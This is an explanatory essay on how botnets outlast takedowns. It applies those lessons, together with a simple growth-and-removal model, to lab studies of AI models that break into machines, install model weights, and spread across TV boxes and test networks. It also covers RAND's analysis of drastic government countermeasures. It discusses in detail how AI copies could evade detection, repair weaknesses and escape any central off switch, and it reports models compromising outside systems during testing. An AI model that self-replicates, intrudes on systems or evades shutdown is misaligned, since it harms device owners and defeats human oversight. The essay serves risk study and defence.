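Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that began as a virus in 2003, lasted until 31 August 2026. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company cut it off. Each infected machine kept a list of others to contact and accepted any machine that followed the network's rules. CrowdStrike joined the network and replaced the machines on those lists with its own servers. The design gave the operator no practical way to upgrade the copies already in circulation, so they all had this weakness and the same method worked against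 all of them.

Some operators add backup channels. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, had four, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* describes a simultaneous strike in May 2026 that cut the operators off, although earlier reports had suggested that the botnet's control system could not be taken down.

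These takedowns all left the malware on the infected machines. Defenders have been much better at seizing control of botnets than at cleaning the computers in them.

### Conficker and the slow cleanup

Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows, appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had released a patch weeks earlier, but one security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US government, estimates that between five and thirteen million computers were infected a year after the outbreak.

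Companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed a group to stop the operator from reaching these machines. At first the group had to block 250 addresses a day. The operator then released a new version, and the group had less than three weeks to prepare to block 50,000 a day, in cooperation with more than 100 countries. The group made a few mistakes but mostly succeeded.

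This effort has to continue as long as the machines remain infected. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had tried the same approach against Srizbi, a large spam botnet. FireEye kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control when the company could no longer afford to continue.

The Conficker group considered not cleaning the infected computers its biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole records from 62 countries to measure how slowly the infections declined. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37 per cent a year. The attackers had long since abandoned the botnet, so this decline mostly reflected cleanup. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

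Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers and their customers remove such infections. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these centres had made a difference to Conficker. In many countries it disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests the owners of the remaining infected computers were less likely than most to replace them. Some providers may also have ignored the infections because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous.

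### Operators and code that came back

GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet that stole bank passwords, first appeared in 2011. The law firm Hunton (2014) cites estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers. CRN's *Zeus Gameover Botnet Disrupted In Crackdown Tied To CryptoLocker* reports that investigators believed it might have stolen more than $100 million. Police and security companies took it over on 30 May 2014. About six weeks later, the Department of Justice reported that all or nearly all the active machines were communicating only with a server set up under a court order, and that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 per cent.

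This cleanup was far quicker than Conficker's, perhaps because defenders began notifying victims at once, while the case was in the news. But by then researchers had already reported that the gang was distributing new malware. American prosecutors had charged a Russian citizen with running the botnet, and ten years later he was still at large.

Emotet shows that even a thorough cleanup may not eliminate a botnet. It began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and grew into a service that installed other criminals' software. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized hundreds of its servers. American officials said it had infected about 1.6 million computers in less than a year. The police then used Emotet's control system to send infected machines a file that removed the program that April.

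Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version on machines it already controlled. The police had removed many running copies of Emotet, but people who could rebuild it were still free and had the code. By early 2022 researchers had counted roughly 130,000 infected computers, less than a tenth of the earlier figure, though the two counts cover different lengths of time. Emotet had long quiet periods after that and has rarely been active since 2023.

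Arresting an operator has sometimes ended a series of botnets. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies Pyotr Levashov, a Russian, as the main operator of Storm, Waledac and Kelihos, which followed one another over about a decade. Police arrested him in Spain in 2017.

Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, survived after its makers were caught. It infected routers, cameras and other household devices, and a 2017 study estimated that it peaked at about 600,000 of them. In October 2016, attackers used it against Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the attack knocked Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users. Internet providers responded very effectively by notifying the owners of infected devices and restricting their internet access. Mirai's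 three makers pleaded guilty in 2017, but one of them had already published the code, and other criminals have been adapting it ever since.

### Kimwolf and the takedowns of 2025 and 2026

Kimwolf, one of those adaptations, grew out of an older botnet called Aisuru in the second half of 2025 and mainly infected cheap Android TV boxes. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* gives its size as more than 1.8 million devices, while The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (2026) puts it at more than 2 million. In November 2025, Aisuru and Kimwolf carried out a record denial-of-service attack that lasted only 35 seconds.

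Defenders began taking down Kimwolf's servers in December, and its developers changed the software in response, according to Unit 42 (2026), a security research team. In January the security firm Synthient publicly disclosed the weakness that had let Kimwolf spread so fast. Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets copied its methods and competed for the same devices.

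In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. Two months later, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man accused of operating Kimwolf. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) also reports that American prosecutors announced seizures aimed at 45 services that sold DDoS attacks.

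New botnets have kept appearing on the same kinds of device. German authorities seized the control servers of BadBox in December 2024, but by March 2025 researchers had disclosed a second version. Defenders have since redirected nearly three million of its devices to a sinkhole, according to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. On 2 November 2026, Krebs on Security reported that Google and its partners had dismantled another botnet, made up of more than 1.3 million TV boxes.

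Takedowns do not seem to have reduced the number of botnet control servers much. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025) counted 17,258 in the first half of 2025, 26 per cent more than in the previous six months. Some of that increase may reflect better detection.

### A simple model of growth and removal

Suppose each copy of a program makes new copies at an average rate *b* per day, and defenders remove each copy at a rate *d* per day. If *b* is greater than *d*, the number of copies tends to grow. A small population may still die out if defenders happen to remove the first few copies before they spread.

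Let *q* be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or copying, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). If it copies itself, there are two copies, and both lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². Therefore

*q* = (*d* + *bq*²)/(*b* + *d*).

This equation has two solutions, 1 and *d*/*b*. If *b* is at most *d*, the first applies and extinction is certain. If *b* is greater than *d*, the second applies, and *n* independent copies all die out with probability

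(*d*/*b*)ⁿ.

For example, suppose each copy makes a new one every five days on average (*b* = 0.2) and lasts about ten days (*d* = 0.1). Ten copies then have a 0.5¹⁰ chance (about 0.001) of dying out. If defenders raise *d* to 0.25, so that a copy lasts about four days, extinction becomes certain.

Defenders who can keep removing copies this quickly don't have to find them all at once. They can also reduce *b* by fixing the weakness that lets the program spread. If *d* stays at 0.1, lowering *b* to 0.1 would be enough.

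Even when extinction is certain, it can take a long time. With *b* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.25, ten copies have about a 90 per cent chance of dying out within 60 days, but a million copies need about 250 days to reach even a 50 per cent chance. Conficker declined far more slowly. At the median rate of decline, 37 per cent a year, a million infected machines would take about thirty years to fall to one.

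### Where the model misleads

The formula assumes that copies survive or disappear independently, so it understates the chance of extinction if they share a weakness. Sality's flaw let defenders isolate the infected machines but not remove the software from them.

A growing botnet also runs out of machines to infect. In the example with *b* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.1, suppose new infections slow in proportion to the share of vulnerable machines already infected. Growth stops when half are infected, because each copy then makes only 0.1 new copies a day, which equals *d*. Asghari and colleagues think Conficker reached such a limit in most countries around the end of 2010. Kimwolf's imitators also had to compete with other botnets for the same devices.

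Removing a botnet program from a computer may achieve little if the weakness that let it in remains, because the computer can be infected with the same program again. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after a cleanup.

The removal rate also varies from place to place. Conficker shrank by about 23 per cent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 per cent in the fastest. If two countries each start with a million infected machines and lose 23 and 50 per cent a year, the first still has about 73,000 after ten years and the second about 1,000. Defenders who relied on an average rate would underestimate how long the last infections could survive.

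Measuring *b* and *d* is also difficult, because a count of infected machines shows only the difference between them. Growth of 10 per cent a day could mean that *b* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1, or that *b* is 1.1 and *d* is 1.0. Ten copies have about a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out in the first case and 39 per cent in the second. Asghari and colleagues had a similar problem with standard epidemic models. For some countries, different combinations of rates fitted the data equally well, so they used a simpler curve that only described the rise and fall in infections.

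### What persistence achieved

Many botnets outlived their takedowns, but the survivors were often of little use to the people who made them. Experts had feared that Conficker could disrupt whole countries. Its best-known use was to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought, according to Asghari and colleagues. After that it did almost nothing for its makers, although it remained on a huge number of machines. There were still more than 2.5 million new infections in 2017 (CyberScoop, 2017).

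Sality's operator kept control for much longer and seems to have earned little from it. Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that Sality infected more than 11 million devices over the years, but only about 15,000 were still connected at the end. CrowdStrike estimates that Sality's main program stole cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000 over roughly eight years, or about $19,000 a year. The operator had other sources of income, and the coins he never spent were worth far more when prices peaked. Still, GameOver Zeus may have stolen several hundred times that $150,000 in under three years.

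A botnet seems to be most valuable when it is large and its operator uses it aggressively, but that is also when police have the strongest reason to attack it. Sality may have lasted partly because it did comparatively little damage, though CrowdStrike attributes its long life to its peer-to-peer design and its ability to keep infecting new files without the operator's help. Sality is the only one of these botnets to have stayed under its operator's control for two decades, so it is a poor guide to how long others could last.

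Remnants of a botnet can still be dangerous if someone else uses them. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the internet addresses with GameOver Zeus infections also had Conficker infections. Some of that overlap may come from several computers sharing an address, but a machine that has been open to one intruder for years is probably open to others. Martin (2026) notes in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that Sality's operator is still unidentified and might try to rebuild the botnet.

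The programs in an ordinary botnet wait for orders, so the botnet becomes nearly useless to its operator when defenders cut it off. A copy of an AI could decide what to do without orders, so seizing the network's communications might separate the copies without making them harmless. Defenders would then depend much more on cleaning the infected machines, which is what they have done worst. However, a remnant as small as Sality's would have very little computing power.

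## AI models on scattered ordinary computers

An ordinary botnet program is small and runs on almost any machine it reaches. To spread, an AI model has to find a machine with enough memory, copy gigabytes of weights to it, and get them running. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether models can do this without human help. All the tests took place in laboratories, mostly on machines that the researchers had made easy to enter.

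### Testing the skills one at a time

In RepliBench (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote 86 tasks to measure four skills a model would need to replicate itself. It would have to obtain resources such as computing power, get its weights out of its developer's systems, install a copy on new hardware, and keep that copy there for a long time. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

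In a summary of seven models, AISI reports that the best consistently did well at obtaining computing power, for example by finding their way around a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. AISI did not claim that a model able to do every task could also do them in sequence. A model with an independent 80 per cent chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 41 per cent of the time.

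*SOCK* (September 2025) is a benchmark that combines results from five tasks into a single score for self-replication. By then some researchers were already claiming that models had crossed the "red line" of copying themselves. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* accepts that these models copied their weights and supporting software to another file system and adapted to errors. But it finds that they fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which means spreading and surviving without human control.

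### Breaking into deliberately vulnerable computers

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into another computer on a test network and leave a working model there, with the same instructions and supporting software as its own.

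The researchers gave the agents a good deal of help. They planted security flaws of four kinds in the targets, told the agents what to do, and supplied the software that let them run commands on other machines. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that the OpenAI and Anthropic models installed Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because their own weights are not public. The results were:

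| Model doing the copying | Model it installed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | Itself | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | Itself | 33% |

The success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in less than a year, measured by the release dates of the two Claude models. But only the Qwen models strictly replicated themselves. Opus 4.6 installs a Qwen model, which would have to make the next copy with its own, weaker skills. If each model has one attempt and the installed Qwen succeeds a third of the time, a chain that starts with Opus 4.6 reaches a second new machine in about 27 per cent of cases (0.81 × 0.33).

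The smaller Qwen model's result is more worrying, because that model did better than one with more than four times as many weights. However, it ran on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that very few households own.

CleverHans Lab, an academic security group in Toronto, tested longer chains by running an AI worm for seven days in a network where each machine it took over became a base for attacking others. Scientific American reports that the network was virtual and isolated, and that the researchers used a freely available model, which they did not name. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not take part, called the work a "wake-up call".

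In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the success rate of a full attack by a worm agent of this kind at about 37 per cent (Clark 2026). With that success rate, the worm can grow if each copy gets at least three attempts, because the average copy then produces 1.11 new ones. If each copy gets only two, the average falls to 0.74 and the worm dies out.

### Fifteen television boxes and eight test machines

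Zhou and Freeman's study for Anthropic, published on 12 October 2026, dealt with much poorer hardware. According to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report, the study divides replication into five steps: a model has to find a target, gain control of it, move the weights to it, get them running, and start again from the new machine.

Zhou and Freeman concentrated on getting the weights running. According to IT-Administrator's *Billighardware als KI-Brutstätte*, they largely left out the break-in because earlier work had shown that small models could do it. They ran several separate experiments, and no single model did everything.

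In one experiment, researchers ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B on 15 connected off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model has 26 billion weights, too many to fit in one box's 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so each box held two of the model's layers. All 15 boxes had to do part of the arithmetic for each token (a word or piece of a word), and together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. The experiment did not involve a model breaking into the boxes or spreading between them.

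In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion weights, tried to get inference running on unfamiliar hardware and succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. Its success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when each instance passed notes about its failures to the next. Advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, made no measurable difference, because the small models often didn't ask it the right questions.

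The most complete test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers isolated this network and left an entry point on each machine unprotected. GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion weights, had to move from machine to machine and get a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on each. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other downloadable model the researchers tested completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

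That is 39 successful installations out of 40. Four of the five trials succeeded completely, but with so few trials, the true rate of complete success could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent.

GLM-5.2 also did not copy itself. It was far too large for the test machines, so it ran on a separate server and directed the work from there. A defender could probably have stopped the spread by switching off that server, because the results for the other models make it unlikely that the small models GLM-5.2 had already installed could continue without it.

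Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the unprotected entry point makes the result look more like an upper limit, but they also point out that Mirai spread using only factory-set passwords. Volný adds that some cheap TV boxes ship with an open entry point, which is how Kimwolf got into so many of them.

### The projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman projected that a model with 30 billion weights or fewer could match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. They extended the past trend in small models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, and called the result a rough estimate. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget he would have guessed summer 2027.

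By the end of November, no published test seems to have confirmed or refuted the projection. Palisade's results suggest that the remaining gap is smaller than it sounds, because in May a model with 27 billion weights completed a replication sequence in a third of its attempts. Small models can sometimes complete the whole sequence on good hardware, but they have not yet done so reliably or on home entertainment devices.

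The date could be too early or too late. An index of general ability may be a poor guide to one specialised task, and the comparison depends on five trials of one large model. On the other hand, inherited notes improved a small model's results without any new training, and the index would not capture that kind of improvement.

The projection is also about skill, not speed. A more skilful model of the same size would run no faster on a TV box, but it might make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens for the same job.

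### What a copy could do at 0.39 tokens a second

At 0.39 tokens a second, generating 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. A person can carefully read that much text, roughly 750 English words, in a few minutes. An agent can easily use that many tokens planning before it acts.

Anthropic estimates that at this speed, Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new device, which corresponds to between 100,000 and 210,000 tokens. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. By contrast, Tom's Hardware notes that a conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

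The boxes were also on one local network. In a real botnet they would be in different homes, and the data for each token would have to pass through all of them. If each step between homes added 50 milliseconds, 15 steps would add three-quarters of a second per token, and generating 1,000 tokens would take about 55 minutes in total. At 200 milliseconds per step, it would take more than an hour and a half.

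A model divided among 15 boxes also stops when any of them goes offline, unless another box can take over. If each box is on 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on at once only 46 per cent of the time. Arab 48's *Anthropic warns of AI worms able to spread across smart devices* (2026) says such malware could keep working after some devices were disabled. That is true of a large network with many copies, but not of a single copy without spare boxes.

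Slow copies could still become numerous. A botnet of Kimwolf's size, with about two million devices, could hold some 133,000 copies of the Gemma model. Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's time, even at 28 hours each, but thousands of agents would share the work. If each copy could make another in 71 to 150 hours, and defenders removed none, growing from one copy to 133,000 would take about 17 doublings, or between 50 and 106 days.

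That assumes a copy has to solve the setup problem only once for all 15 boxes. If it had to solve it again for each box, each doubling would take 44 to 94 days, and the same growth would take between two and four and a half years.

As with botnets, growth also depends on how long each copy lasts. At Conficker's median rate of decline, an infected machine lasted a little over two years on average. A copy that needs 15 such machines, and stops when it permanently loses one, would last about 53 days. That is ample time if making a new copy takes less than a week. If it takes 44 to 94 days, the population might barely grow or might slowly die out, and copies that spent all their time replicating would have none left for other work.

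### Household devices, rented servers and data-centre chips

TV boxes are among the weakest machines that an AI could use. Google's *Blazing fast on-device GenAI with LiteRT-LM* reports 52 tokens a second for Gemma 4 E2B, a very small model, on recent consumer hardware. That is more than 130 times the speed of the TV boxes, although Gemma 4 E2B is much less capable than the model they ran.

Data-centre chips are faster still. At 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, while IT-Administrator gives a total of 80,000. Anthropic equates a fleet of that size with about 40 H100s, so one H100 serving many copies at once can produce roughly 1,300 to 2,000 tokens a second, the same as 50,000 TV boxes combined. Those boxes would cost about $2.75 million new, while an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars.

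The faster machines also tend to have owners or providers who watch them more closely:

| Where a copy runs | Time to produce 1,000 tokens | What the owner or customer might notice | What a provider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen cheap TV boxes | About 43 minutes | Perhaps a slower or warmer box | Large file transfers and steady traffic between homes |
| Recent phone or laptop, very small model | About 19 seconds | Heat, a drained battery, slow programs | Large file transfers |
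| Rented cloud server | Seconds or less, depending on the chip | An unexpected bill, if someone stole the account | Payments, account details, heavy use of chips |
| Hijacked data-centre chip | Under a second, counting all the copies it serves | Missing capacity and delayed work | Unexplained use of chips, power and network |

Few people check what their television box is doing, and Volný notes that the owners would not know about the hidden user. But according to IT-Administrator, an internet provider's monitoring would show multi-gigabyte files and constant traffic between devices, and a worm that spread faster would be easier to see. Providers would still have to check, and the slow cleanup of Conficker suggests that some would not act on what they found.

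An AI that rents a server doesn't have to deceive a separate owner, but renting leaves a record of who paid, which can help the provider work out which machines to delete. Using a stolen account avoids this problem only until the real customer sees the bill.

Hijacked data-centre chips would give an AI by far the most computing power per machine, but they are expensive, so their operators track how customers use them. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic expects future systems might break into data centres to grow faster, but its experiments did not demonstrate this. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within a year an AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, which is far beyond anything in the October study.

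Zhou and Freeman are unsure which kind of machine a self-replicating AI would use. In passages quoted by Cybernews, they imagine a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured devices, a model that quickly breaks into data centres, and one that cheats people out of credit for computing power. A defender who monitored only TV boxes would miss the last two.

### Who could switch off the agents of 2026

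The agents in the 2026 incidents ran on computers controlled by developers or their testing partners, who could therefore switch the agents off. In three of these incidents, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said it was not.

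An agent can also spread without copying its weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes agents that copy only their instructions from models that copy their weights. The first kind needs very little memory on each new machine, because the model runs on a company's servers. That company can stop all of these agents by refusing to serve them, if it can tell them from ordinary customers. Once a model has copied its weights to other people's hardware, no company has that power. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes the October study as saying "there's no centralized point to shut off".

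### The sceptics and their critics

Many security specialists think these tests make the danger look closer than it is. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, said Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". He valued the research but expected the results to look much less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

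O'Reilly also objected that the files are too large to move quietly. Other experts agreed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, saying that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. They were more worried about human attackers using AI than about models moving around the internet on their own.

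The objection about size is strong for the largest models and weaker for small ones. At two bytes per weight, the Qwen model with 122 billion weights takes up 244 gigabytes. The one with 27 billion, which replicated more often, takes up 54, and the 8-billion-weight model that GLM-5.2 installed takes up 16. O'Reilly's objection about monitoring was about companies, which may employ people to watch their networks. Hardly anyone does that at home, so his objection suggests that a dispersed AI would do better in homes than in offices, though homes would also give it the least computing power.

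Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has raised a different doubt, that technology vendors exaggerate threats. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the subject because it sells models whose weights it keeps secret, and its study warned about models that anyone can download. Engadget also points out that the company filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies are genuinely worried about their competitors being reckless.

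The suspicion is reasonable, but the study also reports results that weaken the case for an imminent catastrophe, including a speed of 0.39 tokens a second and the failure of every small model to complete the sequence alone. Palisade and the Toronto group, which don't sell AI models, found related abilities. But Palisade exists to draw attention to such dangers, so it would be useful for others to repeat its tests. The projection deserves the most suspicion, since it depends on a choice of trend and nobody can check it yet.

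Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, thinks self-replicating models are coming but doubts they will do much that is new. Mirai already worked on many kinds of device, though a person had to adapt it to each new type of chip. Bailey accepts that AI could automate this work but does not think Anthropic demonstrated it convincingly. He expects AI to change "the economics between attackers and defenders".

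Bailey also considers "self-replicating" a misnomer for a model divided among many devices, because no device receives a complete copy. He expects most machines in a real AI botnet to run a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, the model would be held on fewer, more valuable machines, which would be better targets for defenders than two million TV boxes.

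Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI security expert who now runs the security company RunSybil, puts more weight on adaptability. Older worms follow fixed instructions, whereas a model can look for a way round an unfamiliar obstacle. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, worries that some of his colleagues do not take the new risks seriously enough. Arab 48 reports both views.

These positions are closer than they appear. Bailey is probably right that the first AI botnets will resemble existing ones and that patches and good passwords will stop many of them. But easier adaptation could matter a great deal even if every technique is old. In August 2026 CrowdStrike cut Sality's operator off from the infected machines by using a weakness he had no practical way to repair in copies already in circulation. Copies of an AI that could rewrite their own supporting software might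 repair such a weakness, although no published test has shown a model doing this while defenders were trying to remove it.

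## How governments could find and remove a dispersed AI

Each copy of a dispersed AI would be easy to destroy, because anyone who can reach the infected television box or office computer can unplug or wipe it. But the copies would run on machines and networks that people use for other purposes, so a government that tried to remove them all quickly would also damage systems people depend on.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the most extreme measures. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, assumed an AI spreading around the world and posing an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. That excluded cutting power to particular data centres, and he set aside missile strikes because they would be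 hard to carry out globally.

### A nuclear pulse

The first option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires below. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre wire picks up 500 volts, enough to destroy some small components. Longer wires pick up more, and a slower part of the pulse can wreck the power grid.

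Buildings provide a good deal of protection. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, so the same wire inside would pick up about 50 volts. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the only way to know how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse. A drive with no cables attached would probably be among the devices most likely to survive.

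The attack would also take many warheads. Increasing the yield barely helps, because above a certain yield the field stops getting much stronger. One explosion produces more than 75 per cent of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A higher explosion would reach a larger area, but with a weaker field.

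A nuclear electromagnetic pulse would deprive people of electricity, communications and the computers they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the launch for an attack on them and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse would make sense only if it destroyed enough electronics, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the pulse harmed the AI more than it harmed people, and nobody struck back. He considers it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. If officials knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there instead.

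### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop copies from spreading and working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The internet consists of separately run networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. To force this, the US government would need control of nearly all these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic safeguards might also reverse the change.

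The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, is a more accessible target. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day after the root servers went down. An AI could also use numerical addresses directly. Vermeer points out that the system solves a human problem, so losing it might inconvenience people more than the AI.

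The third way is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites and private networks would still work, and Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available. Even a slow link of 10 megabits a second could carry the 54-gigabyte model in Palisade's tests in 12 hours.

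An internet shutdown would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment. It would also leave every existing copy of the AI in place, and people would have to find and delete them without using the internet to coordinate.

### Software that hunts the AI

Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with specialised AI tools. One version, which he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin". These programs would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the AI needs. They would have to break into computers and adapt faster than the AI could remove them. A built-in off switch would help people remove them afterwards, but the AI might find and use it first.

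The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI that would look for copies and delete them. To win, it might need as much independence as its target, and its makers could then lose control of it too. Its main advantage would be hardware. A government that devoted 4,000 H100s to the hunt would have about a hundred times the computing power of two million hijacked TV boxes.

The Welchia worm is a modest precedent for a hunter/killer AI. Someone released it in August 2003 to break into Windows computers, delete another worm called Blaster, and install the patch that kept Blaster out. Welchia was meant to help and was far simpler than a hunter/killer AI would have to be, but it still did serious harm, producing so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy's intranet.

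Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them to clean up after other measures had contained the AI, because the tools cannot immediately cut off its power or network access.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not stop an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. His conclusion is convincing for the AI he assumed, which could survive without human help, but less so for a population of weak copies, because he deliberately left out slower, local and cooperative measures.

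### When nobody knows who is attacking

All these measures assume that a government knows it is fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which the players did not know this at first. RAND ran it four times from the spring of 2025, each time with 11 to 14 players in the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

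At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to decide whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Nobody knew what their goals were.

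During the first half, the players could not settle on a decisive response because the best response depended on who had attacked, and the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks.

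Players found some steps that made sense regardless of who was attacking. They could better defend critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could shut them down selectively. The government would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that built and ran those systems.

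Players in every run wanted to strike back once they knew the attacker was an AI, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a confidential line to Beijing, set up before any crisis. In one run, they worried that the AI might have compromised ordinary communications.

The exercise is good evidence about how officials might reason. It is weak evidence about whether an AI could be stopped, because RAND wrote a scenario in which the agents had already spread everywhere. Given that premise, it is unsurprising that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

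### Graduated response

Gruetzemacher's taxonomy is meant to match the response to the danger. In Class 0, officials or companies take local measures that affect at most one data centre. In Class 1, they shut down groups of data centres, cut parts of the network or disable robots. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of power and production.

If an AI is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher would have officials move up through these classes, getting more senior approval at each stage and keeping each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If people have lost control by accident, for instance because many AI systems are reacting to each other too quickly, he prefers automatic circuit breakers, like the trading halts stock exchanges use when prices fall too fast or the emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors. Circuit breakers are quick to reset,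 and governments could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty.

He also sorts hostile AIs by how capable and how well established they are. A capable AI that has just escaped may still depend on a few identifiable machines, so local measures could work for a short period. A "swarm" of weaker copies on cloud servers and household devices is harder to eradicate. The worst case is an AI that is both capable and well established.

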